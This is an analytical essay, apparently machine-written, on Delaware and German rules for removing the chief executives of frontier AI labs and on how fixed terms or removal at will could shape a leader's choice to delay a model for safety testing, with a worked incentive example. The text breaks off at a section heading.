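# Board power to remove the heads of frontier AI labs, and its effect on long-term safety decisions

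## What removing a chief executive involves

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The chief executive runs the lab from day to day, and the board of directors oversees the chief executive and can usually dismiss them. A lab sometimes has to choose between selling a model now and spending longer on making it safe, and the chief executive tends to have the most say in that choice. The rules on who can dismiss the chief executive, and on what grounds, may therefore affect how much risk a lab takes.

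Most of those rules come from the company law of Delaware, the US state where most large American companies incorporate. Anthropic and the nonprofit behind OpenAI are both incorporated there.

### The chain of control

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everybody else. Anthropic points out in a public description of its governance that this arrangement consistently favors the stockholders' financial interests. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock.

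In a young company, the stockholders with the most influence are usually investors. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) describes how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in startups, ask for board seats and preferred shares with extra rights in return for their money. As a group, these firms often hold most of the votes, and through the board they can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers.

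A company can also give a separate body the power to choose its directors. Anthropic created a special class of stock and gave all of it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company. The stock lets the trust elect and remove a share of the directors that grows over time to a majority. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the for-profit company. In both cases the directors still pick the chief executive, so a trust or nonprofit that wants a new one has to work through the board.

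### Dismissing an officer

The board dismisses officers, including the chief executive, while stockholders remove directors, who are the members of the board. Stockholders can also replace the whole board, and the new directors can then dismiss the chief executive. News reports tend to confuse these three acts, probably in large part because one person is often both chief executive and director.

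Delaware's default rules are in sections 141 and 142 of its General Corporation Law. Under section 141(a), the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Under section 142(b), the bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. Section 142 mentions the removal of officers but doesn't specify who may remove them. One interpretation, in a guide for founders on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' articles, is that section 142(b) gives this power to the board or to whomever the bylaws name.

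In *Gorman v. Salamone*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2015) of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, had already rejected much of that reading. John Gorman, a stockholder who could vote a majority of the stock of Westech, a financial company, rewrote the bylaws so that stockholders could remove officers. He then used the new bylaw to oust the chief executive and elect himself. Noble ruled the bylaw invalid. He reasoned that deciding who runs the company is one of a board's main functions, and that it is hard to see how a board without that power could set a long-term strategy. He also foresaw that stockholders and the board could keep replacing each other's choice of chief executive indefinitely. He advised majority holders to use their votes to change the board instead.

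A company can still expressly reserve the removal of officers for stockholders in its charter, according to *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note on the case by the law firm Hodgson Russ. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding document and outranks the bylaws, which are its internal rulebook.

A minority of the board may be enough to dismiss a chief executive. Under section 141(b), a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of nine, three directors can carry the vote if only five attend. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the board, and they can require more than a simple majority vote. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, so a chief executive who sits on the board can force the others to meet by withholding consent. At Westech, Gorman and one ally rejoined on a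 separate phone line after the other directors had adjourned, and voted the chief executive out. Noble gave that vote no effect because two people were not a majority of the board.

Directors can remove a chief executive without stating a ground, and apparently with little or no warning. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp* (2014) describes a chief executive who held voting control of his company, and whose board ousted him without telling him that his dismissal was on the agenda. He lost his challenge, though on a narrow point. Justice Jacobs, writing for the state's Supreme Court, treated the removal as at most voidable, meaning that it stood unless a court set it aside, and found that Klaassen had accepted it for too long to object. Hogan Lovells' *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance in CEO Removal* goes further, interpreting another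 Chancery ruling to mean that directors must not actively deceive the chief executive but owe no advance notice, and that they may act on a credible risk before any harm has occurred.

Directors can tolerate a chief executive's conduct for some time before removing him. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, describes a chief executive who resisted succession planning and asked the directors in turn at a board meeting whether they would fire him. He later approved a $15 million bonus for employees without informing the board. The directors eventually dismissed him, and a Delaware court confirmed that they had the authority to do so.

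All of this describes *removal at will*, in which a board can dismiss a chief executive by a valid vote without stating a ground. It could do so because it dislikes their strategy. Under *removal for cause*, the board can act only on listed grounds, which might include taking bribes but not launching a model late. A *fixed term* is a set period in office during which the board can remove the holder only for cause, if at all. For example, a board might be able to cut short a five-year appointment only for fraud. Not every stated term is fixed in this sense. Gorman's bylaw had the board elect officers for a year but let it remove any of them at any time, so the one-year term gave them no protection from removal.

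For most chief executives, any protection against removal would come from an employment contract. A guide on JD Supra advises founders to negotiate a clause that allows termination only for cause, which would require the board to identify a specific breach of the agreement. It also suggests severance pay, which makes removal more expensive without taking away the board's vote. A founder with enough bargaining power might obtain a veto over their own removal.

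### Removing a director and replacing the board

A chief executive can keep their board seat after the board dismisses them. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that only the stockholders can remove a director. Some companies avoid this situation by tying a board seat to the chief executive's job, as Westech did.

Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. The exceptions cover companies with cumulative voting, where a stockholder can cast all their votes for a single candidate, and companies with a *classified board*, whose directors are elected in groups in different years. If nine directors sit in three groups of three, an outsider who wins every contest still needs two annual elections to gain a majority. A Delaware company can leave up to 13 months between annual meetings,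 according to *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016).

Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders can remove members of a classified board only for cause, and the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) describes the threshold for proving cause as high. A company with neither a classified board nor cumulative voting cannot limit removal in this way. In *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, the Court of Chancery struck down for-cause provisions in a company's charter and bylaws (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2016).

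A classified board protects directors, and its effect on the chief executive depends on what those directors want. Stockholders cannot quickly replace the directors, whether to force out a chief executive the board supports or to keep one it wants to remove.

Nutrisystem, a US company, had a bylaw that required a *supermajority* (a share of votes set above one half) for stockholders to remove a director, in this case two-thirds of the voting power. In *Frechter v. Zier*, Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2017) ruled the bylaw unlawful because section 141(k) gives that power to a simple majority. He noted that the statute treats charters differently, and that a charter may require a larger share of the stock for a corporate action. Under section 141(b), however, a bylaw can raise the number of *directors* needed for a board decision. It seems, then, that a lab could make its chief executive harder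 to dismiss with a bylaw requiring six votes out of nine, but could not use a supermajority bylaw to protect its directors from removal by stockholders.

In a *controlled company*, one holder or group controls a majority of the votes. When Facebook, now Meta, sold shares to the public in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg's stock carried ten votes a share, which gave him 57 percent of the voting power with 28 percent of the economic stake. A chief executive in that position can in principle replace a board that threatens to dismiss him, but in practice voting control may not be enough. Klaassen had it too, but a stockholders' agreement guaranteed investors certain seats on the board, and he objected too late.

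### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its charter states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or plan to be.

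Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Directors of a conventional company may consider other groups only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). A conventional board could still approve a delay for safety, but it would have to believe that the delay would benefit stockholders financially, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits or protecting the brand.

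The duty is hard to enforce. Directors do not owe it to the public or to anyone else who stands to benefit, and only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over a breach. In a private company worth $500 billion, that is roughly $10 billion of stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

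If a stockholder does sue, the directors have a safe harbour. The law treats them as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) summarises the case in which the court first applied this test, on July 29, 2026. A PBC short of capital had taken convertible debt from two existing investors, which would raise their ownership from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders complained that the directors in charge had not properly tested the market for a better deal. The judge dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a PBC cannot aim only for the best value for stockholders, even in a sale of control.

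The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can delay a launch for the public's sake, but it can also weigh the same interests and approve the launch. Anthropic said it created its trust partly because the PBC form legally allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. The PBC subchapter of Delaware law has no rule on the chief executive's tenure, so the board can dismiss the chief executive as in any other Delaware company.

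### Three more months of testing

A *costly safety decision* is a choice that gives up revenue, speed or market position now to lower a later risk. Suppose a lab has a model ready to sell, but its testers have seen it behave in ways they cannot explain and ask for three more months. The delay costs the lab three months of sales, and a rival may launch first. Everyone on the board will notice both losses. In return, the lab gets a smaller chance of some later harm, but if the testing works, that harm never happens and nobody can see what was prevented.

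A chief executive considering the request knows something about who could dismiss them over the answer. A board might dismiss them for granting the three months if it cares mainly about revenue, or for refusing if it cares mainly about safety. A fixed term would protect both cautious and reckless leaders.

The threat of removal also has to be believable. *Formal authority* is the power to remove a leader under law, charter or bylaws. *Effective authority* is the ability to remove a leader and make the removal last, even if staff, investors, business partners or government oppose it. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner caution against confusing legal control with actual power, citing OpenAI, whose board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but reinstated him within days. A chief executive who expects to survive a dismissal in the same way has, in practice,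 much of the security of a fixed term.

Is a leader more likely to grant the three months when serving a fixed term that the board cannot cut short over a disagreement, or when keeping the post only as long as the board has confidence in them?

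## How the threat of dismissal affects a costly safety decision

A chief executive who already wants the three months of testing is more likely to allow it when serving a fixed term than when a board that mainly wants revenue can dismiss them. One who doesn't want the testing will probably allow it only if refusing could get them dismissed. Advocates of protected tenure tend to assume a cautious leader and a commercial board, while advocates of removal tend to assume a reckless leader and a cautious board.

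### The case for a protected term

The argument for protecting leaders from dismissal has four premises: the losses from a safety delay show up early, the benefits come late or are never seen, the people who vote on the leader judge by what they can see, and the leader wants to keep the job. If all four hold, a leader who delays a model looks worse for a while than one who launches it, and may be out of office before anything happens to vindicate the delay. A fixed term would give the leader time to wait for that evidence.

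Labs say that pausing training can hurt their business. Anthropic warned in its share offering filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

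The cost is harder to see in Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest model. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called this a substantial delay because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and they closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If stockholders had seen the delay mainly as lost sales, the price should have fallen.

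One day's trading is weak evidence, though. In his essay, Amodei also called for regulation that would slow his rivals, which investors might have liked regardless of the delay, and the shares could have risen for unrelated reasons. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept smaller-scale research going, which makes up some of the lost time, so the delay was smaller than it sounds. The delay may also have earned Anthropic some immediate goodwill, since Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

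The premise that the benefit comes late or unseen best fits the largest risks, such as people losing control of an AI system. Smaller harms have arrived quickly and in public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each hacked into outside organizations. A director who has read that list can imagine what three more months of testing might prevent. But the incidents show the harm from too little care in general, not what any particular delay achieved. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November, and if the delay works, he will have no visible result to cite.

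Among the voters, stockholders mostly see sales and share prices, while directors can ask for test results and question the testers. Outside assessors could tell them more. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged. Such assessors might tell a board that extra testing had found a serious flaw, which would give the leader some credit for the delay long before any harm would have occurred.

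The remaining premise is that leaders want to keep their jobs. This seems true of most chief executives, although a wealthy founder may care far more about influence than salary. A few would rather resign than launch a model they thought dangerous, so a fixed term makes little difference to them.

### The case for removal

A chief executive who wants to be first to market, owns a lot of stock and thinks the testers worry too much may care less about the risk than the board does. On this view, only the threat of dismissal makes such a chief executive act as the board wants.

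Economists have long argued about a similar problem in ordinary companies. Michael Jensen saw pressure from investors as discipline, a view that Stein (1989) describes and disputes in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. Those on Jensen's side of the debate argue that managers who complain about the pressure want to keep their freedom to run companies as they please. A board might be equally suspicious of a chief executive who asks for protected tenure for the sake of safety, because it cannot know in advance how the executive will use it.

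This argument has weak premises too. The overseers might not care more about safety than the leader does, even at a public benefit corporation. The argument also assumes that they find out about the refusal. A delay is visible to the board, but when a chief executive turns down a request for more testing, the model ships on time and the launch looks like any other. Unless the testers can report directly to the board, it may never learn that they asked.

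A board can also influence a chief executive without dismissal, by changing their pay or requiring board approval for launches. But a chief executive whom the board cannot dismiss can resist these measures more easily, at least until the resistance is serious enough to count as cause for dismissal.

### A worked example

Both cases fit into one inequality. The leader accepts the delay if

a + (r_s − r_c)V > k

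Here *a* is the value the leader personally puts on the safety gain, *k* is the leader's personal loss from the delay, and *V* is the value of keeping the post. Refusing the delay raises the chance of dismissal by r_s, and accepting it raises the chance by r_c. A leader who accepts gains *a* but loses *k* and an expected r_cV, while one who refuses loses an expected r_sV. The inequality compares these two outcomes.

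Let V = 100 and k = 5. These numbers are hypothetical, and only their relative sizes matter. The table gives the left-hand side of the inequality for a leader who cares about safety (a = 10) and one who doesn't (a = 0). Each leader accepts the delay if their figure is above 5.

| Tenure rule | r_s | r_c | Leader with a = 10 | Leader with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | 0 | 0 | 10, accepts | 0, refuses |
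| Removal at will, commercially minded board | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2, refuses | −8, refuses |
| Removal at will, safety-minded board | 0.10 | 0.02 | 18, accepts | 8, accepts |

A fixed term leaves the decision to the leader's own values. A cautious leader then delays even if the board is commercially minded, but a safety-minded board can no longer use the threat of dismissal to make an indifferent leader delay. When the leader is cautious and the board is safety-minded, the delay happens with or without a fixed term.

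The safety-minded board's advantage is fragile, however. If the board learns of only half of all refusals, r_s falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the indifferent leader's figure drops from 8 to 3, and they refuse. They also refuse if the board learns of every refusal but staff and investors would reverse half of its dismissals, because the figure then drops from 8 to 4, which is still too low.

Making the job less valuable weakens both kinds of board. If generous severance pay cut *V* to 50, the cautious leader under the commercial board would reach 6 and accept the delay, but the indifferent leader under the safety-minded board would reach only 4 and refuse. Smart and Sturm describe a political version in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, where term limits make office less valuable and politicians move closer to their own preferences.

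A renewable term protects a leader best at the start, and the voters' preferences regain their influence as the reappointment vote approaches. Suppose the commercially minded board cannot dismiss the leader for five years but then votes on reappointment. A delay in the final months would be fresh in the directors' minds. If it hurt the leader's chances as much as it would under removal at will, the cautious leader's figure would return to 2 and the leader would refuse the delay. If the delay came in the first year and only a quarter of its effect on the vote remained, the leader would lose 2 instead of 8, leaving a figure of 8, and would accept the delay.

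A single term with no reappointment would avoid that vote, but the leader might still become less patient toward the end. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) cites research that found more *short-termism* among chief executives close to retirement, meaning that they gave up larger later benefits for results visible now. They may leave before the later benefits arrive, and a departing leader with another career ahead may be thinking about the next employer.

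Pay in company stock affects *k* under any tenure rule. If a delay would reduce the value of the leader's shares enough to raise *k* from 5 to 12, even the cautious leader with a fixed term would refuse, since 10 is less than 12. Under the safety-minded board, that leader would still accept, since 18 is more than 12. If a delay instead raises the share price, as Anthropic's may have done, *k* is smaller for a leader who owns shares and could even be negative.

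### Careers and reputation

The inequality takes the chances of dismissal as given. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) helps explain why those chances would depend on a leader's results. In his model, nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is. Employers see only output, which combines ability, effort and luck. When output is high, they raise their estimate of the manager's ability and pay more in the next period, so the manager works harder now even without a bonus. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it when judging ability, but the manager has to keep it up because anyone who eased off would look less able than they are.

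Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm a company, depending on how closely the manager's gain in reputation matches the company's financial gain. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

A board creates a similar motive if it judges its chief executive's ability by this quarter's sales, except that the chief executive risks dismissal rather than lower pay. Safety work fits Holmström's model poorly in one respect, because employers in the model cannot see effort, while a board usually knows when the company has delayed a release and could allow for the lost sales. The board may find it harder to tell whether the delay was wise or whether the chief executive was using safety as an excuse for a late product.

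The model also implies no general bias for or against caution. If a board rated its leader on safety incidents, the same concern for reputation would encourage more testing. Holmström's reasoning can explain why r_s and r_c aren't zero, but which is larger depends on what the board measures.

Tenure and severance pay can improve decisions by reducing the career stakes, according to research that *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) draws on. But a fixed term removes only the pressure from the current board. A chief executive who hopes to raise money for another company later still has reason to protect their reputation among investors.

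### Pressure from the stock market

Stein showed that managers can sacrifice a company's future to raise current earnings even when the market is fully rational. In his model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up investments that would have paid more later, for example by spending less on looking after clients. Investors see the earnings but not the sacrifice. They know that all managers face this temptation, so they discount the reported earnings. Investors would still discount the earnings of a manager who refused to inflate them. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone would be better off if managers stopped inflating and investors stopped discounting, but neither side can rely on the other to stop.

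The size of the effect depends on how much the manager cares about today's share price. Let *s* be the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell soon, *d* the discount rate, and *w* the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. An extra dollar of earnings today raises the forecast for every later year by *w*, and so raises the share price by w/d. The manager pockets a fraction *s* of that increase and bears only a fraction 1 − s of next year's loss. The lowest return at which they will still invest is then

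(1 + d)/(1 − s) × (1 + sw/d) − 1

If managers sell no shares, the minimum return they require from a hidden investment is the discount rate, say 10 percent. If they sell 5 percent of their shares and investors give current earnings a weight of one half, that minimum rises to about 45 percent. Managers would then turn down every hidden investment that returned less, including many that would have made the company more valuable.

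The model depends on the sacrifice being hidden, and Stein points out that managers are least likely to cut investments that show up clearly in the accounts, such as a new factory. A six-week training delay that the chief executive announces in an essay is about as visible as a factory. It is much harder for outsiders to see how many hours testers work, how much computing power they get for experiments and how many odd results they have time to follow up. By Stein's reasoning, a lab under pressure from investors might keep its public pauses and quietly skimp on testing.

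*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* raises a common objection to worries about impatient stockholders, which is that traders can profit as soon as the share price reflects an investment, without waiting for it to pay off. That seems right for investments traders can see, and the rise in Anthropic's shares is at least consistent with it.

But investors can react well to an announcement even when managers are investing too little. Stein makes this point about studies in which share prices rose when companies announced new investment. If managers only approve projects with very high returns, the share price should jump at each announcement, even though the managers have rejected plenty of worthwhile projects that nobody heard about. Similarly, investors might welcome the one delay a lab announces while its managers turn down several others that would also have been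 worth the cost.

Stein expected less of this pressure at start-ups whose future depends on products they have yet to develop, because current earnings reveal little about their prospects. Frontier labs may have faced less of it when they had little to sell, and probably face more now that their revenues are large. The pressure also depends on what investors measure. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that shift between pursuing growth and pursuing profit margins as stock market investors emphasize one or the other. A lab whose investors watch its growth has a reason to launch early.

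In Stein's model, the pressure is stronger when a takeover is likely or when the company will have to sell new stock, so job security would remove only part of it. A chief executive with a guaranteed ten-year term would still need to raise money for chips and data centers, and a lab that stays private has to persuade private investors. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because of safety concerns. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, suspects that high costs, mounting losses and volatile valuations also played a part.

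Most chief executives don't sell a fixed fraction of their stock each year, as managers do in Stein's model, but his conclusion seems fairly close to how managers behave. Manso cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast.

### Tolerating early failure

Manso asked how a company should treat someone who has to try things that will probably fail. His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. An employee can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method looks worse than the familiar one at first, but a single success would make it look better.

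Suppose the familiar method works half the time. The new one has an estimated 45 percent chance of working, and that estimate would rise to 70 percent after one success. Someone who uses the familiar method twice can expect one success in total. Someone who tries the new method first, then keeps it if it works and goes back if it fails, can expect 1.04. The new method is therefore worth trying, even though it will probably fail in the first period.

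An ordinary bonus for good results would discourage an employee from trying a new method, because the familiar one is more likely to earn the bonus in the first period. Manso's best contract pays for two successes in a row or for a success that follows a failure, but not for an early success that doesn't last. If the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the contract may also pay for that failure, since it is a sign that the employee tried the method.

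The company also has to commit to these terms in advance and tell the employee promptly how the first attempt went. If it can offer only one period's contract at a time, encouraging the experiment costs more and is sometimes impossible. Manso therefore sees a use for several practices that are usually criticized, including large severance payments and *entrenchment*, where a leader is protected enough to stay on despite poor results or conduct. Shareholders may have to promise to keep a manager they would later prefer to fire.

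Manso's result on dismissal supports protected tenure only in some cases. The threat of being fired pushes employees toward the familiar method, but it also keeps them from shirking. The company should be slow to fire when the new method is harder for the employee than the familiar one, because the first effect is then stronger, and quick to fire when the main risk is shirking. At a lab, shirking might mean announcing a three-month safety delay and doing little safety work during it.

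Safety work resembles the new method in Manso's model in that it often means trying techniques that may not work, and a leader who funds it gives up a surer return. But in the model, everyone eventually sees whether the new method succeeded, and the contract rewards that success. Successful safety work often produces no event for a board to reward. The board could instead pay the leader for intermediate results, such as testers finding and fixing a dangerous behavior before launch. Without such rewards, protection from dismissal gives the leader Manso's tolerance for early failure but not the reward for later success.

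### When caution looks like the safe choice

Pay is central to Manso's contracts, but it may not motivate a very rich founder. Aghion and Jackson (2014), in *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, study leaders who care only about staying in office, so the threat of dismissal is the only incentive. A leader is either competent or incompetent, and at first nobody knows which. In each period, the leader chooses between a conservative action, which brings no gain or loss and reveals nothing, and a risky one, which can bring either a gain or a loss. Only competent leaders get useful hints about when the risk is worth taking.

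If the overseers decide each period whether to keep the leader, the leader does best by always taking the conservative action. The overseers then learn nothing about the leader's competence and have no reason to replace the leader, since a replacement would cost money and be no more likely to be competent. Aghion and Jackson show that, if everyone acts only on current beliefs about the leader's competence, the overseers can end up worse off than if they had replaced the leader every period.

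At an AI lab, either delaying a model or keeping pace with competitors could be Aghion and Jackson's conservative action, the choice that reveals least about a leader's judgment. A delay may fit because nobody finds out what an earlier launch would have done, whereas a launch can go publicly wrong. If so, frequent votes would make leaders too cautious, the opposite of what the case for protected tenure assumes. But a delay loses sales, while Aghion and Jackson's conservative action has no visible downside. A delay also starts to look like a mistake if a rival then launches a similar model and no harm follows. Where every competitor is launching as fast as it can, keeping pace with them may reveal less about a leader's judgment than delaying would.

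In the model in *On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk* (Dutta and Yanni, 2017), overseers do better if they can commit to a rule in advance. A probationary period followed by permanent tenure for leaders who do well tends to be the better rule when replacing a leader is expensive. If replacement is cheap, a suitable rule is to sometimes dismiss leaders at random when they take the conservative action. Limiting leaders to two periods also helps considerably when overseers cannot commit.

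A probationary period would let a lab's board watch a new chief executive handle a few requests for more testing before it gave up the power of dismissal. The chief executive might not behave the same way afterward. In Aghion and Jackson's model, leaders differ in competence and want only to stay in office, so once their jobs are secure they lose nothing by acting on the evidence. A chief executive with a large shareholding and a rival to beat has reasons to ignore the evidence, and may have been careful during probation only because the board was watching.

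## Fixed terms and protected tenure in companies

In the worked example, a fixed term reduced the leader's chance of dismissal to zero. Few American chief executives are that well protected. Many have contracts that make them expensive to dismiss, and some are protected from stockholders but not from their own board.

### Whom each protection covers

*CEO contractual protection and debt contracting* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 80 percent of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies, had an employment or severance agreement with their chief executive in 2008. If an employment agreement states a five-year term and the board dismisses the chief executive after two years, the company owes whatever the contract promises, but a court will usually award money rather than order reinstatement. Such a contract makes dismissal expensive but does not guarantee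 the chief executive a fixed term in office.

Severance pay would hardly deter the board of a large lab from removing its chief executive, since a payment of $50 million is 0.01 percent of the value of a company worth $500 billion. Severance may influence the chief executive more, as in the worked example, but probably not a founder with billions of dollars of stock.

Many chief executives' contracts use the term "cause" only to decide whether a dismissed executive receives severance pay. Under these contracts, the board can still dismiss the executive without cause if the company pays severance. A for-cause requirement protects the executive's position only if it limits the board's power to dismiss.

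Founders are often protected by shares with extra votes instead, as Zuckerberg was at Facebook. *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018) describes how Google and LinkedIn also went public with such dual-class shares. Facebook and LinkedIn had classified boards too.

| Protection | Whom it protects | Against whom | How the chief executive can still lose the post |
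|---|---|---|---|
| Severance pay | The chief executive's income | The board | The board dismisses them and the company pays |
| Contract with a stated term | The chief executive's income until the term ends | The board | The board dismisses them and the company pays for the breach |
| Removal only for cause | The chief executive's post | The board | The board establishes a listed ground |
| Classified board | The directors | Stockholders and hostile buyers | The directors themselves dismiss them |
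| Founder voting control | The founder | Other stockholders, and indirectly the board | The directors act before the founder can replace them |

### The German management board

The managers of a German stock corporation, or Aktiengesellschaft (AG), have the clearest fixed term in company law. An AG has two boards. The management board runs the company "on its own responsibility" under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, in the English text of LawEuro's *Stock Corporation Act* (2021). The supervisory board appoints the managers, oversees them and can dismiss them. Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025) notes that the company's articles cannot give the power of dismissal to another body, whereas a Delaware charter can reserve it for stockholders.

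Section 84 lets the supervisory board appoint a manager for up to five years and then reappoint them. The limit is six years in an SE, a type of company formed under European Union law, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). DCGK's *German Corporate Governance Code*, a set of recommendations for listed companies, advises limiting a first appointment to three years. This short first term is a little like the probationary period in Dutta and Yanni's model, but a longer term follows it instead of permanent tenure.

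During the term, the supervisory board can dismiss a manager only for an important reason. The Act's examples are a gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company properly, and a vote of no confidence by the stockholders' meeting, unless the stockholders acted for plainly arbitrary reasons. FGvW's *Stock Corporation Law* describes a case in which Commerzbank, a large German bank, decided to shrink its management board during a restructuring and dismissed a manager whose term ran until May 2017. In April 2014 a Frankfurt court ruled that shrinking the board was not an important reason for dismissal.

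Suppose a German lab's chief executive grants the testers their three months and the supervisory board disagrees. The disagreement alone would probably not count as an important reason for dismissal. But if the stockholders then voted no confidence because of the lost sales, the supervisory board could dismiss the chief executive, since lost sales are hardly an arbitrary reason. The German term therefore protects a cautious leader from either body acting alone, but much less from both acting together. In companies where employees and stockholders have equal representation on the supervisory board, commercially minded investors would also have to deal with directors who represent the staff.

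A careless leader gets the same protection. If the chief executive refuses the three months, a supervisory board that cares about safety could remove them only by showing that the refusal was a gross breach of duty or by persuading the stockholders to vote no confidence. A refusal based on a debatable reading of the test results might not be a gross breach, and stockholders who want an early launch have little reason to help. The company could have to keep this leader for several years.

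A fixed term may protect less in practice, because a dismissal under section 84 takes effect immediately and stands until a final court judgment declares it invalid. A chief executive who wins in court two years later will have missed the important decisions made in the meantime. The threat of an unlawful dismissal can therefore influence a leader, particularly one who cares more about running the company than about compensation.

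The supervisory board and a manager can also agree to restart the manager's term early. GÖRG's *Premature Reappointment of Executive Officers of German Public Limited Companies* reports a case in which the supervisory board appointed an officer for a further five years and he resigned from his existing term the same day, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed. A board that does this regularly can keep its chief executive from ever reaching the final year of a term, but it also makes a mistaken appointment last longer.

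### Longer contracts and research spending

Every AG follows the same rule, so comparing AGs cannot show whether it makes their leaders more patient. Economists have instead compared companies whose chief executives have different contracts, usually on their patents and research spending.

Measures such as research spending are only proxies for decisions about catastrophic risk. A chief executive who keeps funding research in a bad quarter accepts a loss now for a benefit later, as does a leader who delays a model over safety concerns. But the company hopes to keep the profits from its research, whereas the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes mostly to people outside the company. A patient leader might also spend research money on making models more capable, which could add to the risk.

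*CEO Contractual Protection and Managerial Short-Termism* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) found that chief executives protected by employment or severance agreements less often cut research and development (R&D) just to keep earnings from falling. The effect grew with the length and monetary value of the protection, and was larger at companies with more short-term institutional investors. Where the pressure to cut R&D was strong, protection lowered the probability of a cut by 21.1 to 24.3 percentage points, according to a press release from the American Accounting Association.

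This is a large effect. If half of the unprotected chief executives in that position would cut R&D, only 26 to 29 percent of the protected ones would. The main doubt is whether the contracts caused the difference. A board that already thinks long term may be more willing both to protect its chief executive and to tolerate a bad quarter, so the difference may come from the board's patience rather than the contract.

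In *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Groen-Xu used regulatory limits on the length of chief executives' contracts to estimate how contract length affects innovation. Such limits change contract lengths for reasons that have little to do with a particular board's attitude. They estimated that an additional contract year led to higher-quality innovation. Chief executives with longer contracts put more money into exploratory research and gave the heads of research longer-term incentives.

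Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing tenure length, and its results favor longer terms. But the contracts differ from the fixed term in the worked example, because most American boards can end a contract early by paying the chief executive. The results may therefore come partly from chief executives expecting to stay and partly from their knowing that they would be paid if they left.

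Protecting a chief executive from the board can lead others to watch the company more closely. In an earlier draft of *CEO contractual protection and debt contracting*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2016) found that lenders put more financial covenants into loans to companies with protected chief executives. These are conditions the borrower has to meet, such as keeping earnings above a certain multiple of interest payments. If a lab borrowed heavily for data centers, a safety delay might bring it close to breaching a covenant, regardless of its chief executive's contract.

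### The last year of a term

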